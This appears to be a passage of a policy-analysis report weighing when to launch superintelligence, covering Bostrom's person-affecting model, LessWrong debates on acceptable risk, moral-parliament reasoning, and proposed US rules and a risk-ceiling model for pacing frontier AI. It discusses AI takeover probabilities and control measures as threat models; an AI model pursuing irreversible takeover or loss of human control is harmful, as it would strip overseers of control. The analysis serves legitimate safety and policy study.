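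### Children born during a delay

At current birth rates, about 1.3 billion children will be born in the next ten years. Whether their interests count depends on the moral view we take and on which dates we compare.

| View | Launch now or in ten years? | Launch in ten years or eleven? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | They do not count | They do not count if we decide today |
| Necessitarianism | They do not count, because an early launch would lead to different children | They count, because they will exist either way |
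| Inclusive view | They count, but waiting does them no harm if their lives are worth living | They count, and they can gain or lose |

The right-hand column assumes that the chosen date doesn't change anyone's behavior during the first ten years. By the end of those years, these children would make up about one in seven people alive but a smaller share of each year's deaths, so counting them is a reason to wait slightly longer.

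Under presentism, the best launch date changes as generations replace each other. A presentist who sets a date today ignores the 1.3 billion people who will be born in the next ten years, but if she reconsiders after ten years, she has to count them. She can predict this change of mind now, so it is odd to treat the date she sets today as final.

Bostrom's 2026 paper also models the choice of a launch date, with the same constant risk of death for everyone until the launch. In the basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to a certain level, and each year of safety progress brings that time a year closer. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper worried that a launch might never come, because a calculation redone each year for the people then alive could always give a wait of three more years. This worry is justified only if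 the safety progress fails to arrive, or if the people in charge keep lowering the level of risk they will accept.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the second problem might arise because the people with influence over a launch are never very old or very sick, so waiting a few decades suits them. By then, a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition between developers would probably force somebody to launch, but a single dominant developer or an international body could postpone indefinitely.

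### What living people want

Even if only existing people count, they may care about more than how long and how well they live, as the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the LessWrong discussion. He said people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thinks Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences.

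Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. Concern for children and grandchildren favors launching later, but people also love their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait as long. His paper concludes that these concerns might roughly cancel out. As for understanding the world, he replied that most people already live among devices and institutions they can't explain, and that AI might explain them better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

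The reply about families is reasonable, but it doesn't cover humanity's survival. A person who wants humanity to continue has a reason to wait, and no equally common wish gives a reason not to. Someone with a person-affecting view can count this wish, if the view gives weight to people's goals, because extinction would frustrate the goals of living people who want humanity to have a long future.

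A little concern for the future changes the result a great deal. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model with people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months and expect 1,120 years of life. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. By then the risk would be about 6%, compared with nearly 19% after eight months. (The model has about a quarter of the present population dying during those 11 years, nearly three times as many as the actual death toll implies, so the real sacrifice would be smaller.)

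It is unclear how many people would accept even that much. One participant in the discussion argued that most people show little interest in the distant future, since they are having fewer children and governments have let emissions rise through decades of debate about climate change. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much further for nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

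Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible people equally, and that they spend far more on today's amenities than on the distant future. He is surely right, but as Habryka said, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The person who gives up a tenth of their life expectancy also puts their own interests well ahead of those of future people.

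### Would earlier generations have gambled?

Habryka also thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom didn't answer this directly, but a partial answer follows from his model. Suppose a medieval ruler could have tried an elixir that would either give everyone 1,400 years of life or kill them all. For people with an average of 40 years left, the gamble would have raised life expectancy only if the elixir had at least a 3% chance of working, and no alchemist could honestly have claimed that. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a good chance of succeeding can therefore consistently refuse the elixir and accept launching superintelligence.

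The reply is weaker if the promised lives are longer. For a million years of life, a chance of one in 25,000 would have been enough, which is the kind of tenuous chance Habryka had in mind. A person-affecting utilitarian can avoid this problem by saying that extra years gradually become less valuable, but this also weakens the case for launching superintelligence early.

The objection also shows how little the gamble's effect on later generations would have counted under presentism. If the elixir had failed, nobody alive today would exist. Most of us are glad that our ancestors didn't take such risks, and it is hard to believe that our existence should have had no bearing on their choice. A presentist can still answer that if our ancestors had gambled and lost, we would not exist to regret it.

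### Fates worse than death and safer routes

The reader cousin_it, who feared that a near miss could end in servitude worse than death, was especially worried that powerful people would align an AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. Another commenter replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do every job better than people. cousin_it thought this missed the point, because powerful people enjoy dominating others even when they don't need their labour.

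One participant suggested that Bostrom left out fates worse than death because he limited his paper to "mundane" considerations and set aside "arcane" ones, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. But such fates happen every day, as another participant pointed out, and a technology that could cure every disease could presumably also keep a prisoner alive for centuries.

They are also easy to add to the calculation. If a quarter of failures would be as bad as a success would be good, and the rest would kill everyone, each percentage point of risk removed is worth a quarter more. This favours a longer wait, but only if waiting makes the worse kind of failure less likely. In cousin_it's example the AI does exactly what its owners want, so research on making AI obey its owners wouldn't help. A pause would help if people used it to spread control more widely, but it could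 do harm if it moved development into military hands, one of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong.

Some readers preferred longevity medicine or cryonics to a launch. One of them, quetzal_rainbow, observed that replacing the probability of an AI catastrophe in Bostrom's model with the probability that cryonics fails gives a good argument for cryonics. Bostrom replied that few people want to be frozen, partly because it would cut them off from the society they knew.

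That limits how many people cryonics could save. It still has its main moral advantage over launching advanced AI, because a failed preservation harms only the person who chose it, while a failed launch would also kill people who had refused to take part.

### Who gains from speed

Even among people now alive, the best launch date differs. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and another year of work would lower this to 18%. An 85-year-old has roughly a one in ten chance of dying in the next year, compared with about 0.07% for a healthy 22-year-old in a rich country. Their chances of reaching a successful launch are as follows. (The odds of catastrophe are invented.)

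```
                 launch today     launch in a year
85-year-old:         80%          0.90 × 0.82 = 74%
22-year-old:         80%          0.9993 × 0.82 = 82%
```

The 85-year-old should want to launch now, while the 22-year-old should want to wait. The 22-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes everyone would have after a successful launch, so for now an early launch would benefit them mainly by giving them a better life.

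Present quality of life matters too. Someone who is poor, in pain or oppressed gives up less if a launch fails and may gain more if it succeeds. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries how they would trade poverty against length of life. The typical respondent would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life. This suggests that two years of poverty are at least as bad as losing a year of life, so a year in poverty is worth at most about half as much as a year out of it.

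That gives some support to the claim that the poor have less to lose, but it should have little influence on a decision about AI. Decerf and colleagues did not survey people in the poorest countries, and someone who would give up a lot to avoid poverty may still strongly want to keep living if they are poor. If success would bring centuries of life, a difference in the quality of the next few decades hardly changes the result, and the chance of dying before the launch matters far more.

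### Priority to the worse off

Many policy analysts give more weight to a benefit for someone badly off than to an equal benefit for someone better off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it makes the best delay for advanced AI shorter, because the people it favours tend to be those whom waiting would harm most.

Suppose there are ten 22-year-olds for every 85-year-old, with the same odds as before. If everyone counts equally, waiting a year is slightly better, because an average of 8.93 of the 11 people would reach a successful launch, compared with 8.80 if the launch is today. If the 85-year-old counts more than about three times as much as each 22-year-old, launching today is better.

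Bostrom argues that shorter life expectancy in poor countries outweighs their younger populations, which might otherwise give the poor a reason to prefer a later launch. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but he says it does not disappear.

The argument also assumes that the poor would receive the benefits. One commenter objected that Bostrom's calculations give everybody a longer life, when the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Giving priority to the worse off would then count against the launch, because the poor would share the danger and get none of the extra years. Bostrom sets aside most questions about how the benefits would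 be shared, but his argument from priority depends on the answers.

The old are also not obviously worse off than the young, since they have fewer years ahead but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a disease at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just because he has lived less. If what counts is the total length of a life, the two claims are equal.

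On that measure, people who would die youngest without superintelligence have the strongest claims. In rich countries, Bostrom expects these to be mostly older people, since decades of medical progress should help today's children live to a greater age. People of 100 are an exception because they have already lived longer than a newborn can expect to. In poor countries, where many babies die, he finds the pattern harder to predict.

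### Whether a full lifespan is enough

All of this changes if about 70 years of life is enough for anyone and further years add nothing. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is about whether a person has had as many years as others normally get. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be much longer, but about 70 years would still be enough on the full cup view.

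On the full cup view, most of the extra years from a successful launch have little value, but the young could still lose decades in a failed one. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before they turn 70. If a successful launch guaranteed all 40 but made life no better, it would justify at most a 10% risk of death. In Bostrom's simplest model, that limit was 97%. People over 70 would have little to gain or lose, so giving priority to the worse off would now favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer.

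He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If medicine restored old people's health, and their friends and families could expect to live on as well, he sees no reason why life should stop being worth having at 70. As evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose, he cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have to decide for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

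The argument works well against a cutoff at 70. It doesn't show that the thousandth year would be worth as much as the seventieth, and someone could reject the full cup and still think a few healthy centuries would be enough. The hospital study is also awkward for Bostrom, because the patients would give up hardly any of their remaining life for better health, which suggests that many of them might also refuse a dangerous operation.

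### Exploring a view without endorsing it

Many of Bostrom's critics worry less about his calculations than about how readers will use them. Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because if someone attacks the paper as reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later, particularly if a catastrophe might come before he gets to the rest.

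Habryka similarly complained that the paper often omits its condition about whose interests count. It states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy for developing superintelligence. The condition matters here because a patient's death on the operating table does not prevent the birth of every later generation, whereas human extinction would.

Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. He had done the same with the impersonal view in earlier papers, although that view is even further from how governments behave. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly to support acceleration. Bostrom said this was plausible and that he had never been good at staying on message.

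His defence of the method is convincing, since it would be strange to study only the moral views that favour caution. Habryka's complaint about the wording is also fair. The paper's title mentions existing people and the introduction explains the restriction, but a reader who knows only the line about surgery would not learn that it depends on leaving out future generations.

### Who has to agree

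A launch could be in most people's interests and still be wrong if they had not agreed to it. Häggström argues for informed consent in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he finds a bit excessive. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and Häggström says this omission shows a "shockingly elitist mindset".

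Bostrom's answer to Kulveit also applies here. He said that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help them make it. He was asking how different choices would affect people, regardless of who ought to make them. He added that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process, so people may mainly want to know which way to try to influence it. This explains why the analysis leaves out consent, but it doesn't settle whether a company may launch without consent.

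The people who would die during a delay have not agreed to it either, which is a difficulty for Häggström. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether this matters. One said that regulations which held back medical progress would do grave harm to billions of people. Another called the lost progress a forgone benefit, since a cancer patient can sue the factory that caused the cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The reply was that a government enforcing a pause is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. This is not a good comparison, because a launch endangers everyone, including those who have refused it, and not only the patient. We normally expect more justification from someone who wants to impose a deadly risk than from someone who wants to prevent it.

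Another commenter tested this intuition with a variant of Bostrom's simplest model, in which we kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, instead of taking a 97% risk of killing everyone. The two choices are equal in the model, and killing 97% at least leaves survivors who could have children, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but if it matters morally how people come to die, a calculation of life expectancy, which also leaves out consent, is not enough to determine whether a launch is permissible.

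A majority vote would probably also favour a later date than the one that maximises expected years of life. The world's median age is a little over 30, and most people younger than that are unlikely to die soon. A vote would give each of them the same say as an 85-year-old who is far more likely to die during the wait. So a prioritarian might object to a majority's decision to wait, as Häggström objects to a company's decision to launch.

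People might not vote according to their life expectancy. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question bizarre. A commenter on LessWrong similarly claimed that societies give radical life extension no priority, and that most people regard it as a selfish obsession of the very rich. The hospital patients' attachment to life doesn't refute this, because someone who wants another year at 80 may not want another thousand.

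People's judgments about extinction depend on how the question is worded. The same LessWrong discussion quotes a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. They think mainly of the deaths, as someone with a person-affecting view would. But most did find extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. A referendum on superintelligence could have the same problem. Voters who heard mostly about the 170,000 people who die every day might accept a risk that they would reject if they heard mostly about their grandchildren.

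## How much added risk a year's earlier arrival is worth

Most of the disagreements so far are in effect about the break-even risk reduction, which is how many percentage points a year of delay must lower the probability of catastrophe by to be worthwhile. It is also the most extra risk worth accepting to get superintelligence a year sooner. Calculations without a named source, including all the results in the first table, are this report's own.

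### The views on one scale

On the total view, a year of delay loses the fraction d of the future's value only if the launch would have gone well, because a failed launch would leave no value to lose. Likewise, people now alive who die during the year lose long lives only if the launch would have gone well. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the break-even reductions are as follows.

```
total view:        d × (1 − p)
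existing people:   m0 × (1 − p) − m1
```

The last term is there because people also live through the year of waiting, and one year is about 0.07% of a 1,400-year life.

| How the loss is counted | Yearly loss | Break-even reduction if the risk is already low | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, only cosmic resources lost | 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 points | 0.00000005 points |
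| Total view, other dangers of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| Existing people, actual death rate | 0.77% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Existing people, Bostrom's constant hazard | 2.5% | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 20 million, but neither is very believable. The top row leaves out nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the bottom row assumes people die at three times the actual rate. The middle rows differ by only a factor of seven. If they are right, someone with the total view and someone who counts only existing people will disagree about a year's delay only when it would cut the risk by between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points.

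The second row is much less certain than the third. Its 0.1% is the background extinction rate that Binder assumed in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and nobody has measured it, whereas demographers do count deaths. (The same dangers would also kill people now alive, which would raise the third row to about 0.8.)

### What some people say they would accept

Grace (2025) argued in *Winning the power to lose*, on LessWrong, that those who want to speed up AI and those who want to slow it down mostly want the same thing, since both would benefit from a great future and neither wants to die. If the side that wants speed wins control and is wrong about the danger, it loses too, like a dog that escapes from its owner onto a busy road.

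Several commenters replied that the two sides also have different values. Matthew Barnett, who describes himself there as on the accelerationist side, said that his disagreements with others often depend on questions such as how bad it would be if people's ageing parents died because of a delay. The commenters then began to quantify the trade-off.

Logan Riggs reasoned that because about 1% of people die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by a full percentage point. This is the figure in the third row of the table, rounded up. He added that someone who cared mostly about their own young children would happily wait a year for a cut of 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02. Michael Dickens objected that the 1% rule holds only for people who don't care at all about those not yet born, and Riggs agreed that valuing the unborn would lower the figure drastically.

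The main exchange was between Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka. Their figures describe different things, although they look like competing answers to the same question.

| Commenter | Risk accepted per year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.1% | His own view, all things considered |
| Greenblatt | 0.002% | His own view if deaths are the only cost of delay |
| Habryka | About 0.01% | His guess at what society would endorse |
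| Greenblatt | Nearer 0.1% than 1% | His guess at common sense |
| Barnett | Nearer 1% than 0.1% | His guess at common sense |

Greenblatt's first figure, 0.1%, assumes that at least the United States is already taking strong action against the danger and holding AI back for years. A war or a pandemic could end that careful period, and someone might then build superintelligence under worse management. He put the chance of such an event at around 1% a year, and this concern accounts for nearly all of the 0.1%. Counting only the deaths that occur during a year's delay, his figure falls to 0.002%. Since about 0.7% of people die each year, accepting only 0.002% means treating an existential catastrophe as roughly 350 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive.

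Habryka at first read the 0.1% as a direct trade of extinction risk for an earlier arrival. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get artificial general intelligence a year earlier. Once Greenblatt explained what the figure included, Habryka agreed that it made sense. In a direct trade, Greenblatt would accept only a fifth of the risk that Habryka expects society to accept.

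Greenblatt was less sure that governments are so careful, since they seem to tolerate huge risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. He also suspected that people would judge the same trade differently depending on the starting point. Adding 0.1 points of risk by speeding up may seem worse than leaving 0.1 points in place by refusing to slow down.

People would accept added risk at a rate near 1% per year only until superintelligence arrives, because after that they can't make it arrive any earlier. If a society accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year for a century, its total risk would be 63%. This accumulation is a more serious worry if safety work goes so slowly that the risk stays high for decades.

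How long a delay could be justified depends heavily on the rate chosen. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. Eliminating that risk would be worth about six years of delay at 0.7 percentage points a year, 40 years at 0.1 points and 2,000 years at 0.002 points.

Even so, Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed at least as much about the facts. Barnett doubted that a delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, because he thinks safety research depends on building and using the technology. Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause in general capability gains, during which people could keep using AI, could roughly halve the risk of a takeover. Halving Barnett's 4% would remove two percentage points, which is about enough to justify the pause even if each year's earlier arrival is worth one point of added risk. So Grace seems to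 have been largely right about these two, although their values are far apart.

### What people's behaviour reveals

Barnett's case for a rate near 1% rests on revealed preferences, the values people show through what they do. Individuals spend heavily on healthcare and societies invest in medical research, but both spend very little on preventing extinction. Governments run up debts, national savings are low and birth rates are falling. Barnett took this as evidence that people don't care much about humanity's distant future, but granted that no single piece of it is foolproof.

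Greenblatt replied that the argument would also show people hardly mind dying of old age, because society invests even less in stopping ageing than in preventing catastrophes. He also said he meant that people want their children to grow up and live normal lives, and want the same for at least several generations, not that they care about the year one million.

He then tried to estimate a number from revealed preferences anyway. Americans in their thirties have about a 0.25% chance of dying each year. He started a bit below that and halved it to allow for people's concern for children, which gave about 0.1%. He had little sympathy for the method and said it would have strange implications elsewhere.

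Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine fights ageing under other names. Campaigns against smoking and efforts to reduce air pollution, for example, protect lungs from damage that builds up over time. He predicted that if a therapy against ageing clearly worked, most people would pay a lot for it and voters would support subsidies. Greenblatt partly conceded the point, but guessed that people would still say preventing the deaths of children and younger adults is five to ten times as important as letting the old live to 130. Dividing the 0.7 in the table by five to ten gives roughly 0.07 to 0.14, which is close to his guess at the common-sense figure.

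The argument came up again in 2026 in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, where one participant added that research on personal finance shows people have little concern for the long term. Bostrom suggested that governments may be spending a negative amount on future generations, because they leave behind debts that paid for present consumption.

Low spending on extinction risk is weak evidence about whether people care what happens after they die. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. If AI poses anything like that risk, even people who care only about themselves should be demanding far more protection than they get. The lack of such demand suggests that people either don't believe in the danger or expect somebody else to deal with it.

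Birth rates and debt have similar problems as evidence. A couple who stop at one child know that other people are having children, and their decision has no noticeable effect on whether humanity survives. A government that borrows may expect today's citizens to have much richer grandchildren, as most past generations did. Healthcare spending is better evidence, since people know that disease is real and that the treatment is for them. It shows that they badly want to live longer, but not how they would choose between a longer life and their children's safety.

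Their reactions to gambles suggest a lower figure than the death toll does. Another commenter on Grace's post, David Patterson, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her natural lifetime to 200. If she would otherwise live to 80, this raises her average remaining years from 74 to about 127. Her mother would still be very upset, as almost anyone would, partly because nobody asked her. But most parents would surely refuse if asked. A reply compared the injection to early smallpox variolation, in which people deliberately infected their children with a usually milder case of the disease. Those parents knew that smallpox might well kill the child anyway, so variolation is more like the surgery in Bostrom's analogy.

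Greenblatt also considered a case where delaying the launch could not reduce its risk. He guessed, though he was pretty unsure, that under a common-sense view concerned only with existing people, the launch should be put off forever once expected deaths reached between 5% and 20% of the population. In Bostrom's simplest model, the threshold is 97%. For anyone who shares Greenblatt's intuition, the bottom two rows of the first table are upper limits.

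### Choosing when unsure which view is right

Many people find both views partly convincing, and they still need a way to choose, which Bostrom's paper doesn't provide.

One method is to calculate an expected value across the views, weighting each view's verdict by the probability that the view is correct.

Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely to be right and must decide on a one-year delay that would cut an already low risk by 0.6 percentage points. If only existing people count, the cut is 0.1 points too small to break even, which is equivalent to losing about eight million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. On the total view, if other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the cut is 0.5 points larger than it needs to be to break even. By Bostrom's modest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, that is a gain of 50 trillion lives.

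```
total view:        0.5 × 50 trillion lives gained = 25 trillion
existing people:   0.5 × 8 million lives lost     = 4 million
```

The delay wins easily, and it would win even if this person thought the total view had only a one in a million chance of being right. The main objection to the method is that the view with the largest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how plausible it is. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a real case of this. It says that many effective altruists want a separate framework for AI, instead of the tools they would use for housing, medicine or even war, because they give extinction an extraordinary moral weight. It traces the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

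We could keep the total view's larger numbers from dominating by treating the loss of everything as equally bad on both views. The break-even reduction would then be 0.4 points, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7. But this seems arbitrary, because someone who holds the total view thinks losing 10¹⁶ lives is far worse than losing eight billion, and the new scale removes that difference.

A moral parliament gives each view delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. The delegates bargain over many decisions together, so no one has to add up the values. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom called the person-affecting view a possible "caucus" in such a parliament.

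In the example, each side has 50 of the 100 delegates, so neither can pass anything alone. If they fail to agree, the launch goes ahead today. The delegates for existing people would reject the delay by itself, because it loses the equivalent of eight million lives. But the total-view delegates care very little about how the health budget is spent, so in return for the delay they can offer their votes for a programme that would keep nine million people alive until the launch. That is about one in seven of those who would otherwise die during the year. Both sides prefer this deal to launching today.

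A second year of delay might cut the risk by only 0.3 points. It would lose the equivalent of 33 million existing lives, more than half of a year's deaths. The total-view delegates probably couldn't offer enough to make up for that, so the launch would go ahead after one year. Under the first method, the delay would have continued until another year's work cut the risk by only about 0.1 points. Existing people therefore keep some influence in the parliament however large the future is.

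The result depends on the parliament's rules, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. If a simple majority decided everything, a view with even a slim majority of delegates would never need to bargain. The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If a launch needed the parliament's approval, the total-view delegates could get their delay without conceding anything, and the delegates for existing people would have to offer something in return for an early launch.

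## What the two views imply for slowing AI

A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.7 percentage points, counting only existing people, or by about 0.1 points on the total view if other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year. To decide whether to slow AI down, a government also needs to know how much a delay would lower that risk, and people disagree about this far more than about the break-even figures. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

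### How much risk a delay would remove

In his exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, Matthew Barnett admitted that he had said little to justify his doubt that even a long delay would make AI much safer. Greenblatt thought a pause could halve the risk because far more safety work would get done before the most dangerous systems arrived. He suggested two years and five years as possible lengths for such a pause.

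Even if Greenblatt is right that a five-year pause would halve the risk, the two views can disagree about whether to pause. Nearly 4% of the people now alive would die during the pause, and for them halving the risk makes up for those deaths only if the risk starts above about 7%. On the total view, it only has to start above 1%. Barnett estimates the risk at 4%, which is between these thresholds, so he could accept everything Greenblatt says about safety research and still reject the pause because it would be worse for people now alive.

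Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly, since the catastrophe has never happened. Researchers can count how often today's models misbehave in tests. But a safety method that works on these models may fail on stronger ones, which pose most of the danger, so estimates of the benefit have to rely on arguments and expert judgement.

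In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) largely shares Barnett's premise that safety research depends on having the technology to work with, but concludes that companies should now slow down. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he thinks the 2023 call for a pause came too early, because studying the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are different, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and saying that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Barnett's point counts against pausing before there is anything useful to study, but much less against a pause during which researchers keep working on existing models.

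Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less hopeful about what a year or two could achieve, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He and Amodei could both be right. Cutting a 20% risk to 10% in two years would be a large reduction and would easily justify the delay on either view, but the remaining risk would not be small.

### Four ways to slow a company down

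Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026 the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four rules that the American government could impose on AI companies. The group admits that each rule has weaknesses.

| Rule | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
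| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | It depends on the assessors' judgement and on an honest government |

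The second rule requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

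The group regards the cap on risk as the best rule in principle, because the other three limit speed, which is only a rough guide to danger. Its example covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A cap lowers the risk to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers only as an example. It also concedes that a risk of 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

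### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise to keep the danger below some level and the delay short enough that a rival doesn't take the lead. In the economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Li Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, a company divides its growing computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI systems more capable. Danger comes both from using the current system and from moving to a more capable one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both dangers.

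```
monthly hazard = (danger of using the current model
                  + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)
```

The hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69. The scenario takes its 18 months and 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, and sets a ceiling of about 5% a month for three companies combined. It allows 12 months of delay because the group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without any safety knowledge, just using the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.

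```
reduction needed:                             57-fold, or 5.8 halvings
time per halving with all computing on safety: 2.9 months
shortest time to meet the ceiling:            17.2 months
time available:                               18 + 12 = 30 months
lowest productivity that could work:          17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% of the assumed level
```

If safety research might be less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot promise both things under any rule. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that all computing power goes to safety and none to building the final model.

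Gan then describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original speed, a year late. Because total computing power quadruples during that year, development takes only one eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest goes into more safety research.

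This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at the 69% level of productivity and a 2% risk at the assumed level. Customers get nothing until development finishes in month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years. A regulator sure of the assumed productivity could choose a version with seven and a half months of safety research first, which would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value but leave an 8% risk.

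The low risk comes much more from the safety research than from the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed.

Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgements, not estimates. They also can't be used to work out how much a year's delay improves safety, because that is one of the inputs. Gan treats the AI Futures Project's drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. At that level, an ordinary safety effort halves the danger about every eight months, and each further halving takes no more effort than the last. If Greenblatt's two-year guess is closer to the truth, productivity is about a third of what Gan assumes, and no rule could keep both promises.

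A regulator can still use the test to see that setting a strict ceiling with a one-year deadline relies on fast safety research. Someone who expects slow progress has to relax either the ceiling or the deadline.

### Two pauses counted both ways

The table compares the most cautious version of Gan's policy, a one-year delay that cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, with the two-year pause from the online debate described earlier, which cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. For each, it gives the share of people now alive who reach a successful launch and the expected share of the future's value that survives.

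| | Gan: full speed | Gan: one-year delay | 2% risk: no pause | 2% risk: two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at the actual death rate | 25% | 91.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Total view, other dangers of 0.1% a year | 25% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Total view, other dangers of 1% a year | 25% | 91.1% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Gan's pause is worthwhile by a wide margin on both views. The other pause is not worthwhile for existing people, because about 1.5% of them would die while waiting for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. On the total view, it is worthwhile unless other dangers destroy more than about 0.5% of the future's value each year.

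Existing people can have reason to want a pause without being very pessimistic about AI, because Gan's policy is also worthwhile for them at much lower levels of risk. Some surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 5% and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, about 0.3% would remain. That cut of 4.7 points is several times what existing people need to justify a year's delay. The two-year pause fails because it only halves a risk that was already small. A two-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile for existing people if the risk starts above about 3%.

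Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. If half of such takeovers left people alive and as well off as after a good launch, the two figures for existing people would be about 63% and 95%, so the delay would still be clearly better for them. The table also leaves out the lost services, which existing people have reason to care about if AI is already helping doctors save lives.

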